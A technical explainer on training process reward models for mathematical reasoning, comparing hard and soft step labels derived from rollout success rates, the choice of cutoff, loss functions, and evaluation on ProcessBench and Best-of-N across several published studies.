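# Hard or soft step labels: turning rollout success rates into training targets for process reward models

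## How rollouts become step labels

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a written solution. A step is usually one line or one paragraph. The older alternative, the outcome reward model, gives the whole solution a single score, whereas step scores can show where a solution goes wrong. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, because a program can check the final answer.

The simplest way to use a PRM is to have it pick the best of many solutions a model writes to one problem. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the early use. Later work used the scores in search, to help prune weak partial solutions before the model spends more computation on them. In reinforcement learning, a PRM can also reward the model after each step, not only at the end of its answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Mistral-7B,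 a small open model. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so the step-level rewards account for about two points of each gain.

Training a PRM requires a label for every step, and at first people supplied the labels. The best-known human-labelled set is PRM800K (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), which covers model-written solutions to MATH problems. Labelling is slow and takes skill. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who still hesitated over competition problems when they were unsure how to solve them. Even after giving the annotators reference solutions, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions being labelled, because no three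 annotators out of at most five agreed on where the first error was.

For *VisualPRM*, a PRM for problems with images, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had thirteen people label a test set of 26,950 steps. This took three days, at about 37 dollars per person per day. The training set has about 2 million steps, which would have taken roughly 2,900 person-days to label at the same pace. The team instead sampled 16 rollouts for each step, or some 32 million continuations in total. This takes a lot of computation, though Wang, Li and colleagues judge that the automatic method still costs much less than human annotation.

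### From a solution to a count

The procedure starts with problems whose final answers are known. A model writes several solutions to each problem. Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each generator model, removed duplicates, and kept about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

Each solution is then split into steps, which determines how much text each label covers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, cut each solution at its blank lines. Wang, Gao and colleagues allow at most 12 steps and merge neighbouring ones when there are more, to save computation. Models use blank lines inconsistently. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they found that some solutions were broken into short fragments, while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one paragraph. A single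 label on such a paragraph cannot show which parts are sound and which are faulty. They had a language model redo the paragraph breaks before any human saw the solutions.

For each step, a language model called the completer then continues the solution from the prefix, meaning the problem and every step up to and including the one being labeled. It samples N rollouts, each running to a final answer, and a program checks only whether each final answer matches the known one. Wang, Li and colleagues used N = 8, and their completer was LLemma-7B, an open model they had fine-tuned on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also used N = 8.

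If k of the N rollouts succeed, k/N is a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random sampling) of the success rate r, the true probability that one rollout from this prefix reaches the correct answer. This rate depends on the whole prefix, so an early mistake can lower it at every later step. It also depends on the completer, so a stronger completer will usually raise r even when the step is the same.

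Running rollouts from every prefix is wasteful if the only goal is to find the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, finds it by binary search. The system tests a prefix near the middle of a wrong solution. If some rollouts succeed, the search moves to the later half, and if none do, to the earlier half. A 12-step solution then needs about four tests instead of twelve. The system labels the steps before the first error "correct" and the remaining steps "incorrect". Because it runs no rollouts from the prefixes it skips, those steps have no k/N to use as a label.

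### From a count to a label

Once the rollouts are finished, each step has two whole numbers attached to it, k and N. A hard label turns them into a yes or no by means of a cutoff m:

y = 1 if k ≥ m, and y = 0 if k < m

A soft label keeps the fraction:

y = k/N

Wang, Li and colleagues gave the two schemes their usual names. "Hard estimation" is the hard label with m = 1, or the any-success rule, which counts a step as good if even one rollout reaches the known answer. "Soft estimation" is the fraction of rollouts that reach it. Both define a good step by "its potential to deduce the correct answer", an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search, a family of algorithms best known from game-playing programs, which can value a position by playing on from it many times. They trained their own PRM on hard labels because, they said, it was convenient. With only two possible labels, a standard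 language-model training pipeline works unchanged, using one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

Later papers write the same rules in several notations. Many of them give each step a score, equal to k/N, and call the step correct if the score is above a threshold τ. *SCAN* (2025) and Wang, Gao and colleagues both require a score above 0. Since the inequality is strict and k is a whole number, the translation is:

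- τ = 0 means m = 1, the any-success rule.
- τ = 1/N means m = 2.
- τ = 2/N means m = 3.

Zhang and colleagues explain their threshold of 0 as "any completion succeeds", which fits the strict inequality, where the success rate must exceed the threshold. On that reading, a threshold of 1/8 requires at least two successes in eight rather than one, and the other thresholds they tried, up to 7/8, correspond to cutoffs up to m = 8.

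The notation also varies between papers. The soft label is M/N in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) and K/N in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), where K is the number of successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses K for the number of rollouts.

### An example with four steps

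Take a solution with four steps and run eight rollouts from each. The counts of successful rollouts are 7, 5, 1 and 0.

| Step | Successes out of 8 | Any-success rule (m = 1) | Cutoff of 4 (m = 4) | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two hard labels differ only at step 3, where a count of 1 could arise in two ways. Step 3 may contain a mistake, say x = 2 where x = 3 is right, that seven rollouts carried through to a wrong answer and the eighth corrected. Or the step may be sound but leave a difficult calculation, which the completer managed only once in eight attempts.

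Xie and colleagues treat both situations as sources of labelling error. They call an incorrect step a false positive if it gets a high label because the completer later corrects itself, and a correct step a false negative if it gets a low label because the completer later fails. In the first situation, the any-success rule labels step 3 correct although it is wrong, which makes it a pseudo-positive. In the second, the cutoff of 4 labels a correct step incorrect. The soft label is 0.125 in both situations. No rule based on k alone can distinguish them, and researchers disagree about whether labels should distinguish them.

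Many pipelines then discard some of the steps. Zhang and colleagues remove every step after the first one labeled 0, arguing that a step's validity no longer matters once an error has occurred. One reason for doing this is that the later steps can be hard to call correct or incorrect, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If a solution has x = 2 instead of x = 3, the algebra that follows may obey every rule and still use the wrong number. Because of this ambiguity, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines its labels by the position of the first error.

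Other teams keep the steps after the first incorrect one. *GenPRM* (2025) sets their scores to 0. Wang, Gao and colleagues train on all steps using the rollout labels, and they compared this with training only on steps up to the first incorrect one. When they used each PRM to choose among eight solutions, average accuracy was 41.1% with all steps and 40.6% without the later ones. On their own test of step judgements, the scores were 62.0 and 61.6. The choice seems to matter little, at least in that setting.

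When a pipeline discards the steps after the first 0, the cutoff affects how much training data remains. Under the any-success rule, the first 0 in the example is at step 4, so the pipeline keeps all four steps. With a cutoff of 4, the first 0 is at step 3, so it discards step 4.

### Training on the labels

For each step the PRM outputs a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly p fits the label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

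L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Training sums this loss over the steps of a solution. The formula works for any y from 0 to 1, though people often introduce it for yes-or-no labels. With y = k/N, it equals the average of N yes-or-no losses, one for each rollout, k with target 1 and the rest with target 0. In that sense, a soft label is a compact way to train on every rollout individually.

The other common choice is squared error:

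L = (p − y)²

For a single step, both losses are smallest when p equals y. At that point squared error is zero, but cross-entropy is zero only if the label is exactly 0 or 1. At step 2 of the example, where the soft label is 0.625, cross-entropy cannot go below about 0.66 (using natural logarithms), however good the model is. A higher cross-entropy in a soft-label run than in a hard-label run therefore does not, on its own, mean a worse PRM.

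The choice of label can change whether training raises or lowers a step's score. Suppose a half-trained PRM scores step 3 at 0.6. The any-success rule sets the target to 1, so training pushes the score up, with a cross-entropy of 0.51. The cutoff of 4 sets the target to 0, so training pushes the score down, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. The soft label sets the target to 0.125, so training also pushes the score down, but a little less strongly, with a cross-entropy of 0.87 or a squared error of 0.23.

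Teams that train on soft labels do not all use the same loss. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) applies cross-entropy to the fraction of successful rollouts, as does the baseline PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, which uses 16 rollouts per step. Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft labels, so their comparison of the two, among the most detailed available, changes both the label type and the loss.

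### How researchers test a PRM

Best-of-N is the older of the two main tests. A model writes N candidate solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the test checks whether the top-scoring candidate has the right final answer. N here is the number of candidates, not the number of rollouts per step. To get one score per candidate, Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest step score, Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores, and Wang, Gao and colleagues average them.

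A Best-of-N score means little without a baseline and an upper limit to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model, across seven benchmarks. Taking the most common answer, without a PRM, was right 66.2% of the time on average. At least one of the eight was right 74.7% of the time, which is the most any PRM could achieve by choosing among them. Whatever labelling scheme it was trained with, a PRM can therefore beat majority voting by at most 8.5 points, and it can also do worse.

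ProcessBench tests the step judgements themselves. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, the model under test must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none, and its answer is correct if it matches the human annotation. A PRM produces scores, so the tester needs a threshold for deciding which steps count as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error. For PRMs with scalar scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the GSM8K part and used it for the rest.

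The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on solutions that do not. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a PRM that approves nearly everything scores poorly. When Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on the public *Math-Shepherd* data, it was right on 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but only 4.0% of the faulty ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7.

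Best-of-N and ProcessBench can give different results for the same PRM because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, annotators found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Approving such a solution counts as a mistake on ProcessBench, but selecting it in Best-of-N counts as a success.

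## The case for hard labels with the lowest cutoff

The most developed defence of the any-success rule comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues recommended hard labels over soft ones, with the lowest possible cutoff (m = 1). They defend hard labels partly on principle, but their preference for m = 1 is based almost entirely on experiments.

### Correctness as a yes-or-no matter

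Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model in reinforcement learning, which predicts how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. In their view, later steps can't change whether a step is correct, so a wrong step stays wrong even when a completer goes on to repair it. Rollouts measure the chance of success, so a PRM trained on them becomes partly a value model. They suspect that this limits how well such PRMs perform.

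They use this to argue against soft labels. Many correct steps get a target below 1 only because the completer sometimes fails after them. Training then pulls the scores of correct steps down towards those of faulty ones, and the model becomes worse at telling the two apart. Suppose that steps 1 and 2 of the four-step example are both correct. The soft labels train the PRM to score them 0.875 and 0.625, although neither is more correct than the other.

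Zhang and colleagues also object that eight rollouts are too few to estimate a fraction well. More rollouts would reduce the variance, but they doubt that the gain would justify the computation. In the version published in July 2025, they add that extra rollouts cannot remove the cases where the completer reaches the right answer from a wrong step.

The two schemes differ only on steps with some successful and some failed rollouts, which the any-success rule rounds up to 1. Both assign 0 to the same steps, so the dispute is about whether all the other steps should share one target.

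The argument from principle does not justify m = 1 specifically, because a cutoff of 4 also gives yes-or-no labels. A hard label also comes from the same rollouts as a soft one, so it is still an inference about a step's correctness from what a completer did afterwards. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and they rate labels from human annotators, or from a language model asked to judge each step, above any rollout label. They recommend the any-success rule to people who have to rely on rollouts.

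### The Qwen experiments

For their first trial, Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each, using Qwen models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. A Qwen2.5-Math model of matching size then ran eight rollouts from each step. They trained one PRM on any-success labels and another on soft labels, both starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They cut each solution after the first step labeled 0. Both schemes assign 0 to the same steps, so the two PRMs should have trained on the same text, though with different losses.

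On Best-of-8, the hard-label PRM averaged 65.5% and the soft-label PRM averaged 64.4%. Hard labels were ahead on five of the seven benchmarks and tied on the other two. The largest gap was on OlympiadBench, where hard labels scored 43.7% and soft labels scored 41.0%. Both PRMs scored below plain majority voting, which reached 66.2%.

On ProcessBench, the PRMs trained on hard and soft labels both averaged an F1 of 40.2, and their scores were within 0.6 points of each other on each of the benchmark's four parts. A third PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, reached 56.5 with far less data. At this stage, the choice between hard and soft labels mattered much less than where the labels came from.

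Hard labels did better than soft ones once the team filtered the data. Consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the rollout labels and a language-model judge agree about its first error, and it cut the set from 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Before filtering, the two PRMs again tied at 40.2 on ProcessBench. After filtering, Zhang and colleagues report 66.5 for hard labels and 49.3 for soft ones. On Best-of-8, the filtered data gave 67.2% with hard labels and 65.4% with soft.

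Their paper gives inconsistent figures for the Best-of-8 gap before filtering. The chart of filtering results shows both PRMs at 65.4%. But in a separate comparison of ways to combine step scores, multiplying the scores gives 64.4% for the soft-label PRM trained on 3 million solutions and 65.5% for the hard-label one. These are the figures from the first trial, and the PRMs are probably the same ones, since 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each come to at least 3 million solutions. Hard labels also lead in that comparison when only the lowest step score counts (64.0% against 63.7%) and when only the last one does (66.9% against 65.5%). A small advantage for hard labels on unfiltered data therefore seems more likely than an exact tie, at least on Best-of-8.

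Zhang and colleagues think that noise in the labels had hidden the difference and that filtering exposed it. They may be right, but filtering also changed what the two kinds of label meant. The team used the any-success rule to locate the first error, so in every solution that survived, the judge had also accepted the steps that the rule labelled 1. The hard labels now agreed with a second, separate check. The soft labels still depended on how often the completer failed, so a step that the judge had accepted could keep a target of 0.25 because six of its eight rollouts went wrong.

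The large gap of 17 points on ProcessBench is good evidence that a step should have a target of 1 when there is independent support for its correctness. It is much weaker evidence about raw rollout data, which has no such support and on which the same two schemes tied.

To choose the cutoff, the team trained PRMs on the 3 million unfiltered solutions at each threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 and compared them with the any-success rule. Reading the threshold as a strict inequality, the results were:

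| Threshold | Successes needed out of 8 (m) | Best-of-8 average (%) | ProcessBench average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 65.3 | 40.2 |
| 2/8 | 3 | 65.0 | 39.0 |
| 3/8 | 4 | 64.8 | 37.9 |
| 4/8 | 5 | 64.9 | 36.6 |
| 5/8 | 6 | 64.5 | 35.6 |
| 6/8 | 7 | 64.6 | 33.6 |
| 7/8 | 8 | 64.4 | 29.5 |

Strict cutoffs clearly lower scores. On ProcessBench, the score falls by about a point for each extra success required between m = 2 and m = 6, then by 2.0 points at m = 7 and 4.1 at m = 8, where a single failed rollout is enough to label a step wrong. Best-of-8 scores also fall, but unevenly and within a range of only 1.1 points.

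The evidence for m = 1 over m = 2 is thin, with a difference of 0.2 points on Best-of-8 and none on ProcessBench. If the pipeline also cut each solution after the first step labeled 0 in this experiment, stricter cutoffs left less text to train on, and some of the decline could come from the lost steps instead of the altered labels. A run that kept the later steps at every cutoff would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They also do not repeat the sweep on filtered data.

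### Why a low cutoff protects sound steps on hard problems

A step's success rate depends on how hard the rest of the problem is. If the completer solves a competition problem only one time in five, a sound first step that sets up the right equation might have a success rate of about 0.2, because the completer still has to do nearly all the work. With eight rollouts, a cutoff of four successes would label this step wrong about 94% of the time, while the any-success rule would do so about 17% of the time. The same kind of step in an easy word problem might have a success rate of 0.95, and either cutoff would almost always label it correct.

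A strict cutoff makes the label depend heavily on how hard the problem is. The PRM can then reduce its loss by learning to recognise hard problems and scoring their steps low. Cutting solutions after the first 0 makes this worse. If a correct first step gets a 0, the pipeline discards the rest of the solution, and the PRM trains only on that one wrong label.

The any-success rule errs in the other direction and produces more pseudo-positives than any other cutoff. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which kind of mistake does more damage, and the ProcessBench results from the first trial give some indication. Even with this most lenient cutoff, the hard-label PRM raised false alarms on most error-free OlympiadBench solutions, correctly finding no error in only 28.0% of them, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels.

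False alarms hurt a PRM on both halves of ProcessBench. On an error-free solution, one false alarm makes the PRM's answer wrong. On a faulty solution, the PRM has to identify the first wrong step, so flagging an earlier sound step also loses the point. The hard-label PRM located the error in 13.2% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels. A stricter cutoff gives more sound steps a 0, so it should cause more false alarms, which fits the falling scores in the sweep. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues report averages for the sweep and do not show whether the losses came from false alarms or missed errors.

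### A second test, on problems with images

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) includes an independent comparison of four ways of labelling the same data, though its main subject is how much training data a PRM needs when problems include images. The comparison used an updated release of the VisualPRM training set, with about 565,000 solutions, 3.17 million steps and 16 rollouts per step.

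They trained two open vision-language models, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each for one pass over the data. Cross-entropy is the only training loss they describe, so their comparison probably avoids the change of loss in the Qwen experiments. They tested both models on VisualProcessBench, the VisualPRM team's human-labelled test set, where a model must judge every step, not just find the first error. The scores below are micro-averaged F1, which pools the steps from the benchmark's five source collections.

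| Training label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, m = 1 | 65.12 | 65.57 |
| Hard, m = 2 | 64.26 | 65.27 |
| Hard, m = 3 | 63.02 | 62.72 |
| Soft | 61.54 | 62.23 |
| No PRM training | 52.28 | 49.68 |

The order is the same on both models. Soft labels trail the any-success rule by 3.6 points on InternVL2.5-8B and by 3.3 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These gaps are between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the any-success PRM's gain over the untrained models. Unlike the Qwen team, Li and colleagues found this gap without filtering the data first.

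The lowest cutoff did not score highest on every collection. With InternVL2.5-8B, soft labels did slightly better than m = 1 on the problems from MMMU (62.05 against 61.84) and WeMath (64.38 against 63.56). On WeMath, the hard-label score rose with the cutoff, to 65.09 at m = 3. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, m = 1 beat soft labels on all five collections, but m = 2 was a little better than m = 1 on three of them.

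Li and colleagues give one score per condition, without repeated runs or error bars, as do Zhang and colleagues. Training on random subsets of the data in the multimodal study gives a rough idea of the noise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.82 with 15% of the data, lower than the 61.99 it scored with 10%. With 25%, 35% and 50%, it scored 64.44, 64.77 and 64.54. Scores therefore seem to vary by a few tenths of a point even with large subsets, and by as much as two points with small ones. The 0.3-point difference between m = 1 and m = 2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could easily be chance. The gap of more than three points on the full data, in the same direction for two different models, is less likely to be.

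Much like the Qwen team, Li and colleagues attribute the poor performance of soft labels to the PRM fitting the noise in coarse, noisy success fractions. They also point out that steps with very few successes include both pseudo-positives and sound steps in hard problems. Raising the cutoff relabels both kinds as incorrect, which fixes the labels on the pseudo-positives but mislabels the sound steps.

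Mislabelling sound steps as negative might do more harm than leaving pseudo-positives among the positives, because negatives are rare. Under the any-success rule, only 3.57% of the steps in this training set are negative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that another 2% of steps had exactly one success and that half of those were sound. A cutoff of 2 would label all of these steps negative, and sound steps would then make up about 18% of the negative class. The any-success rule would label them all positive, but the unsound ones would make up only about 1% of the positive class. A small number of mislabelled sound steps can therefore distort much of what the PRM learns about errors.

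Pseudo-positives may still do harm. Li and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on the quarter of solutions with the lowest average success rates, where weakly supported positive labels are common, and it scored 64.18. It scored 64.70 when trained on a different quarter, which favoured solutions with both correct and incorrect steps and had a similar share of negative labels but higher success rates. They conclude that positive labels based on very few successes are often wrong. The difference is small for single runs, but it is in the direction they expected. To address the problem, they leave suspect solutions out of the training set and keep m = 1 for the rest.

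Each study varied the cutoff at only one number of rollouts, so it is unclear how well the advice applies at other numbers. The lowest cutoff, one success, is 12.5% of eight rollouts but 6.25% of sixteen. The Qwen team lost nothing on ProcessBench by requiring two successes in eight (25%), while requiring three in sixteen (under 19%) lowered the score in the multimodal study by between two and three points. These results need not conflict, since the tasks, models and benchmarks all differ, but they do not establish a common fraction at which raising the cutoff starts to hurt. The any-success rule also becomes more lenient as N grows, because each additional rollout is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step, so evidence for m = 1 at eight or sixteen rollouts does not support using it at a hundred.

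### Where each study drew the line at test time

On both benchmarks, a badly chosen decision threshold could make soft labels look worse than they are. A PRM trained on success rates should give a sound step in a hard problem a low score, perhaps 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would then wrongly mark the step as an error, even if the PRM had estimated the success rate perfectly. A PRM trained on any-success labels would tend to score the same step much higher.

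Zhang and colleagues say they followed the ProcessBench procedure, which chooses a threshold on GSM8K and applies it to the harder parts of the benchmark, but they do not report the threshold for either model. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of reusing the GSM8K threshold on two Skywork PRMs. When they gave each part of the benchmark its own best threshold, F1 rose only slightly. Those were different PRMs, however, and a threshold suited to easy problems could especially disadvantage a PRM whose scores follow the success rate.

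The first Qwen trial shows little sign that the threshold put soft labels at a disadvantage. If it had, the soft-label PRM should have raised more false alarms on hard problems than the hard-label PRM. The soft-label PRM approved 29.2% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions and 40.2% of those from Omni-MATH, while the hard-label PRM approved 28.0% and 41.9%. The same check is impossible after filtering, because the paper gives only the averages, 66.5 for hard labels and 49.3 for soft. Some of that 17-point gap could come from the threshold. Hard labels also led by 1.8 points on the filtered data in best-of-8, which doesn't use a threshold.

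Li and colleagues handled this better in the multimodal study. They tried a range of thresholds for each trained PRM on a held-out split and kept the one with the highest micro-F1. The soft-label PRMs could therefore be given a low threshold if it worked best, but they still finished more than three points behind.

A single threshold still had to work for all five collections. If a soft-label PRM gives a sound step in a hard problem the same score as a wrong step in an easy one, no single threshold can classify both correctly. Proponents of hard labels would call this a fault in the scores because only one of the steps is correct, but the equal scores could be right if the PRM is meant to estimate the chance of success.

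## The case for soft labels

People who prefer soft labels usually want the PRM to predict what the rollouts would show. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, describe such a model as a substitute for running compute-intensive rollouts during a search. The model then has to learn the success rate r, and k/N is the obvious label. Sun, Li and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) from the same N rollouts has a lower variance than k/N.

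The any-success rule hides most differences in r. A step with a success rate of 0.5 has at least one success in eight rollouts 99.6% of the time, so it nearly always gets the same label as a step with a success rate of 0.95. This matters when a PRM guides a search. Suppose two partial solutions contain no mistakes, but the completer finishes the first correctly 90% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. With limited computation, continuing the first usually makes sense. Soft labels teach the PRM to prefer it, while the any-success rule labels the second solution's last step 1 about 83% of the time.

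*MM-PRM* (2025), which describes a PRM for mathematics problems with images, gives a fuller list of what a cutoff discards. Besides correctness, the success rate reflects how hard the problem is, how critical the step is, and how uncertain the completer is about how to continue. In the paper's example, a sound step in a visually complex problem may have a low success rate, so a cutoff could label it wrong.

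This example is an argument against high cutoffs but not against m = 1, which usually labels such a step correct. It supports soft labels only if a sound step in a hard problem should get a low score.

The point about critical steps is stronger. In the four-step example, the number of successful rollouts falls from 5 to 1 at step 3, yet the any-success rule gives steps 2 and 3 the same label. The soft labels show that most of the drop in success rate happens at step 3.

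### An early comparison from OmegaPRM

Luo, Liu and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds of label in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). They built OmegaPRM, the system that finds a first error by binary search. It stores each prefix it tests in a tree, along with the fraction of eight rollouts that succeeded. It then searches other failed rollouts from the same tree for their first errors. The search skips many prefixes, but each one it tests has a k/N to train on. OmegaPRM produced about 15 million labels from problems in the MATH training set, and the team used 1.5 million of them.

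Their search treats a prefix as correct if any rollout from it succeeds, but for their main results they train the PRM on the fraction of rollouts that succeed. In their worked example, the search accepts a prefix with a value of 0.25 as correct, but its soft label is 0.25.

They also trained PRMs with hard labels, using the any-success rule, and with a pairwise loss, which compares two possible next steps after the same prefix. If the steps' success fractions are a and b, both above zero, the PRM learns to prefer the first step with probability (1 + a − b)/2. For example, fractions of 0.75 and 0.25 give a target of 0.75.

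The soft-label PRM classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the hard-label PRM and 64.2% for the pairwise one. The pairwise loss also uses the fractions, but only to compare steps with each other. This may have put the pairwise PRM at a disadvantage on a test of classifying individual steps as correct or incorrect.

The 6.8-point lead over hard labels is difficult to interpret without knowing more about the test set. Luo and colleagues say only that it was small and used problems from the MATH test split, not how many steps it had or whether people or rollouts labelled them. If people labelled the steps, the result is direct evidence that training on fractions helps a PRM recognise correct steps. If the labels came from rollouts with a cutoff of one half, the test favoured the soft-label PRM. If they came from rollouts under the any-success rule, the test favoured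 the hard-label PRM, which would make the soft-label PRM's lead more impressive.

With 100 test steps, a gap of 6.8 points would be about one standard error and could easily be chance, but with 1,000 steps it would be more than three standard errors. The share of correct steps is also missing. If it was around 70%, a model that approved every step would have matched the best of the three PRMs.

The main results show that a soft-label PRM can be useful. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, a majority vote over 64 Gemini Pro solutions per problem was right 67.2% of the time. Weighting the votes by OmegaPRM's scores raised this to 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. These PRMs were trained on different solutions as well as different types of label, so the results do not isolate the effect of the labels.

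### A larger gap on problems with images

*MM-PRM* adapts OmegaPRM's search to 10,000 school mathematics problems with images, which gives about 747,000 step labels. It first fine-tunes InternVL2.5-8B on mathematics, then trains the resulting model as a PRM with cross-entropy on soft labels. For comparison, it trains another PRM with the any-success rule and does not mention a different loss for it.

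They used each PRM to pick one of 16 candidate solutions to each of 500 test problems. A random pick was right 33.9% of the time. The table shows the results for six ways of combining the step scores into one score per solution. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p).

| How the step scores are combined | Soft labels (%) | Hard labels, m = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Average | 43.0 | 34.4 |
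| Highest score | 43.4 | 35.6 |
| Product | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Sum of log-odds | 43.2 | 33.8 |
| Average odds | 42.8 | 37.0 |

Soft labels lead in every row, by 0.6 to 9.4 points. With 500 problems, the standard error of a gap is at most about three points, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the larger gaps, though it could explain the gap for the lowest score. But all six rows use the same two trained models, so they are not six independent confirmations.

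The hard-label PRM did so badly that the result is hard to interpret. At best it beat a random pick by 3.1 points, and with one method it did slightly worse than random. In the multimodal study by Li and colleagues, training the same base model on any-success labels raised its step-judgement score by about 13 points. The hard-label run in *MM-PRM* therefore seems to have had a problem beyond the loss of some detail in the labels.

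One possible cause is the learning rate. The team tried several values for MM-PRM on the same 500 test problems that they used to compare the labels, and found that accuracy peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and dropped sharply at higher values. They report no separate search for the hard-label PRM, so the learning rate may have been chosen to suit the soft-label PRM.

Another possible cause is guessing. Half of the 10,000 training problems are multiple choice. If a problem has four options and the completer guesses after a wrong step, at least one of eight guesses will be right about 90% of the time. The any-success rule would then give the wrong step a label of 1, while its soft label would average 0.25. The team does not break down the results by type of problem, but if guessing was the cause, their result would be weak evidence about problems where the completer has to produce the answer itself.

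Like other Best-of-N results, these are also weak evidence of how well a PRM finds errors. The best method in the table rates a solution by its highest step score, which ignores every weak step. In one geometry solution the team presents, the soft-label PRM scored two sound steps 0.83 and 0.68 and the wrong step after them 0.02. A PRM trained on fractional targets can therefore still separate sound steps from faulty ones, though this is a single example that the team chose.

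A score that reflects difficulty can also make it harder to pick the right solution. When the team used MM-PRM to choose among solutions from the original InternVL2.5-8B, averaging the step scores raised accuracy on MathVision, a hard benchmark, from 10.0% to 18.4%. Multiplying them lowered it to 3.8%, well below a random pick. On MathVista, where the model does much better, multiplying raised accuracy from 56.4% to 61.0%. Multiplying probably failed on MathVision because even sound steps in hard problems get low scores, so each extra step shrinks the product and solutions with few steps rank higher. The team did not run this test with hard labels.

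### Whether targets near 0.5 teach less

*From Static to Dynamic* presents Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS), which varies the number of rollouts per step. It starts with six rollouts and groups them by length and by the model's confidence while generating them. It then adds rollouts to the groups with the least certain success rates, up to a total of 32. Steps with estimates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, compared with about seven for steps below 0.2 or above 0.8.

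The AMCS team trains on soft labels to avoid wasting this extra precision. They also claim that soft labels regularise training, that is, keep the PRM from fitting its data too closely. They say targets near 0 or 1 give strong training signals, while uncertain targets near 0.5 "naturally contribute weaker gradients".

The formula for the gradient does not support this as a general claim. A PRM computes a raw number for each step, and a function called the sigmoid turns it into a score p between 0 and 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the raw number is:

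p − y

Li and colleagues use the same difference in their analysis of hard labels. The pull on the score therefore depends on how far the score is from its target, wherever the target lies:

| Current score p | Target 0 | Target 0.5 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Training lowers the score when the number is positive and raises it when the number is negative. If the PRM already scores a step at 0.9, a target of 0.5 pulls four times as hard as a target of 1, and in the opposite direction. The claim is true when the score is close to 0.5. It is also partly true early in training, when scores can be almost anything. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average size of the pull would be 0.25 for a target of 0.5 and 0.5 for a target of 0 or 1.

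The claim also fails late in training. Even if a PRM had learned every success rate perfectly, its scores would differ from the labels because of sampling noise. For a step with success rate r and N rollouts, the typical difference is √(r(1 − r)/N), which for a fixed N is largest at r = 0.5. AMCS reduces this difference by running more rollouts near r = 0.5. The difference is about 0.11 both with 20 rollouts at r = 0.5 and with seven rollouts at r = 0.1. So even with adaptive sampling, steps near 0.5 would not have weaker gradients than steps with a success rate of 0.1.

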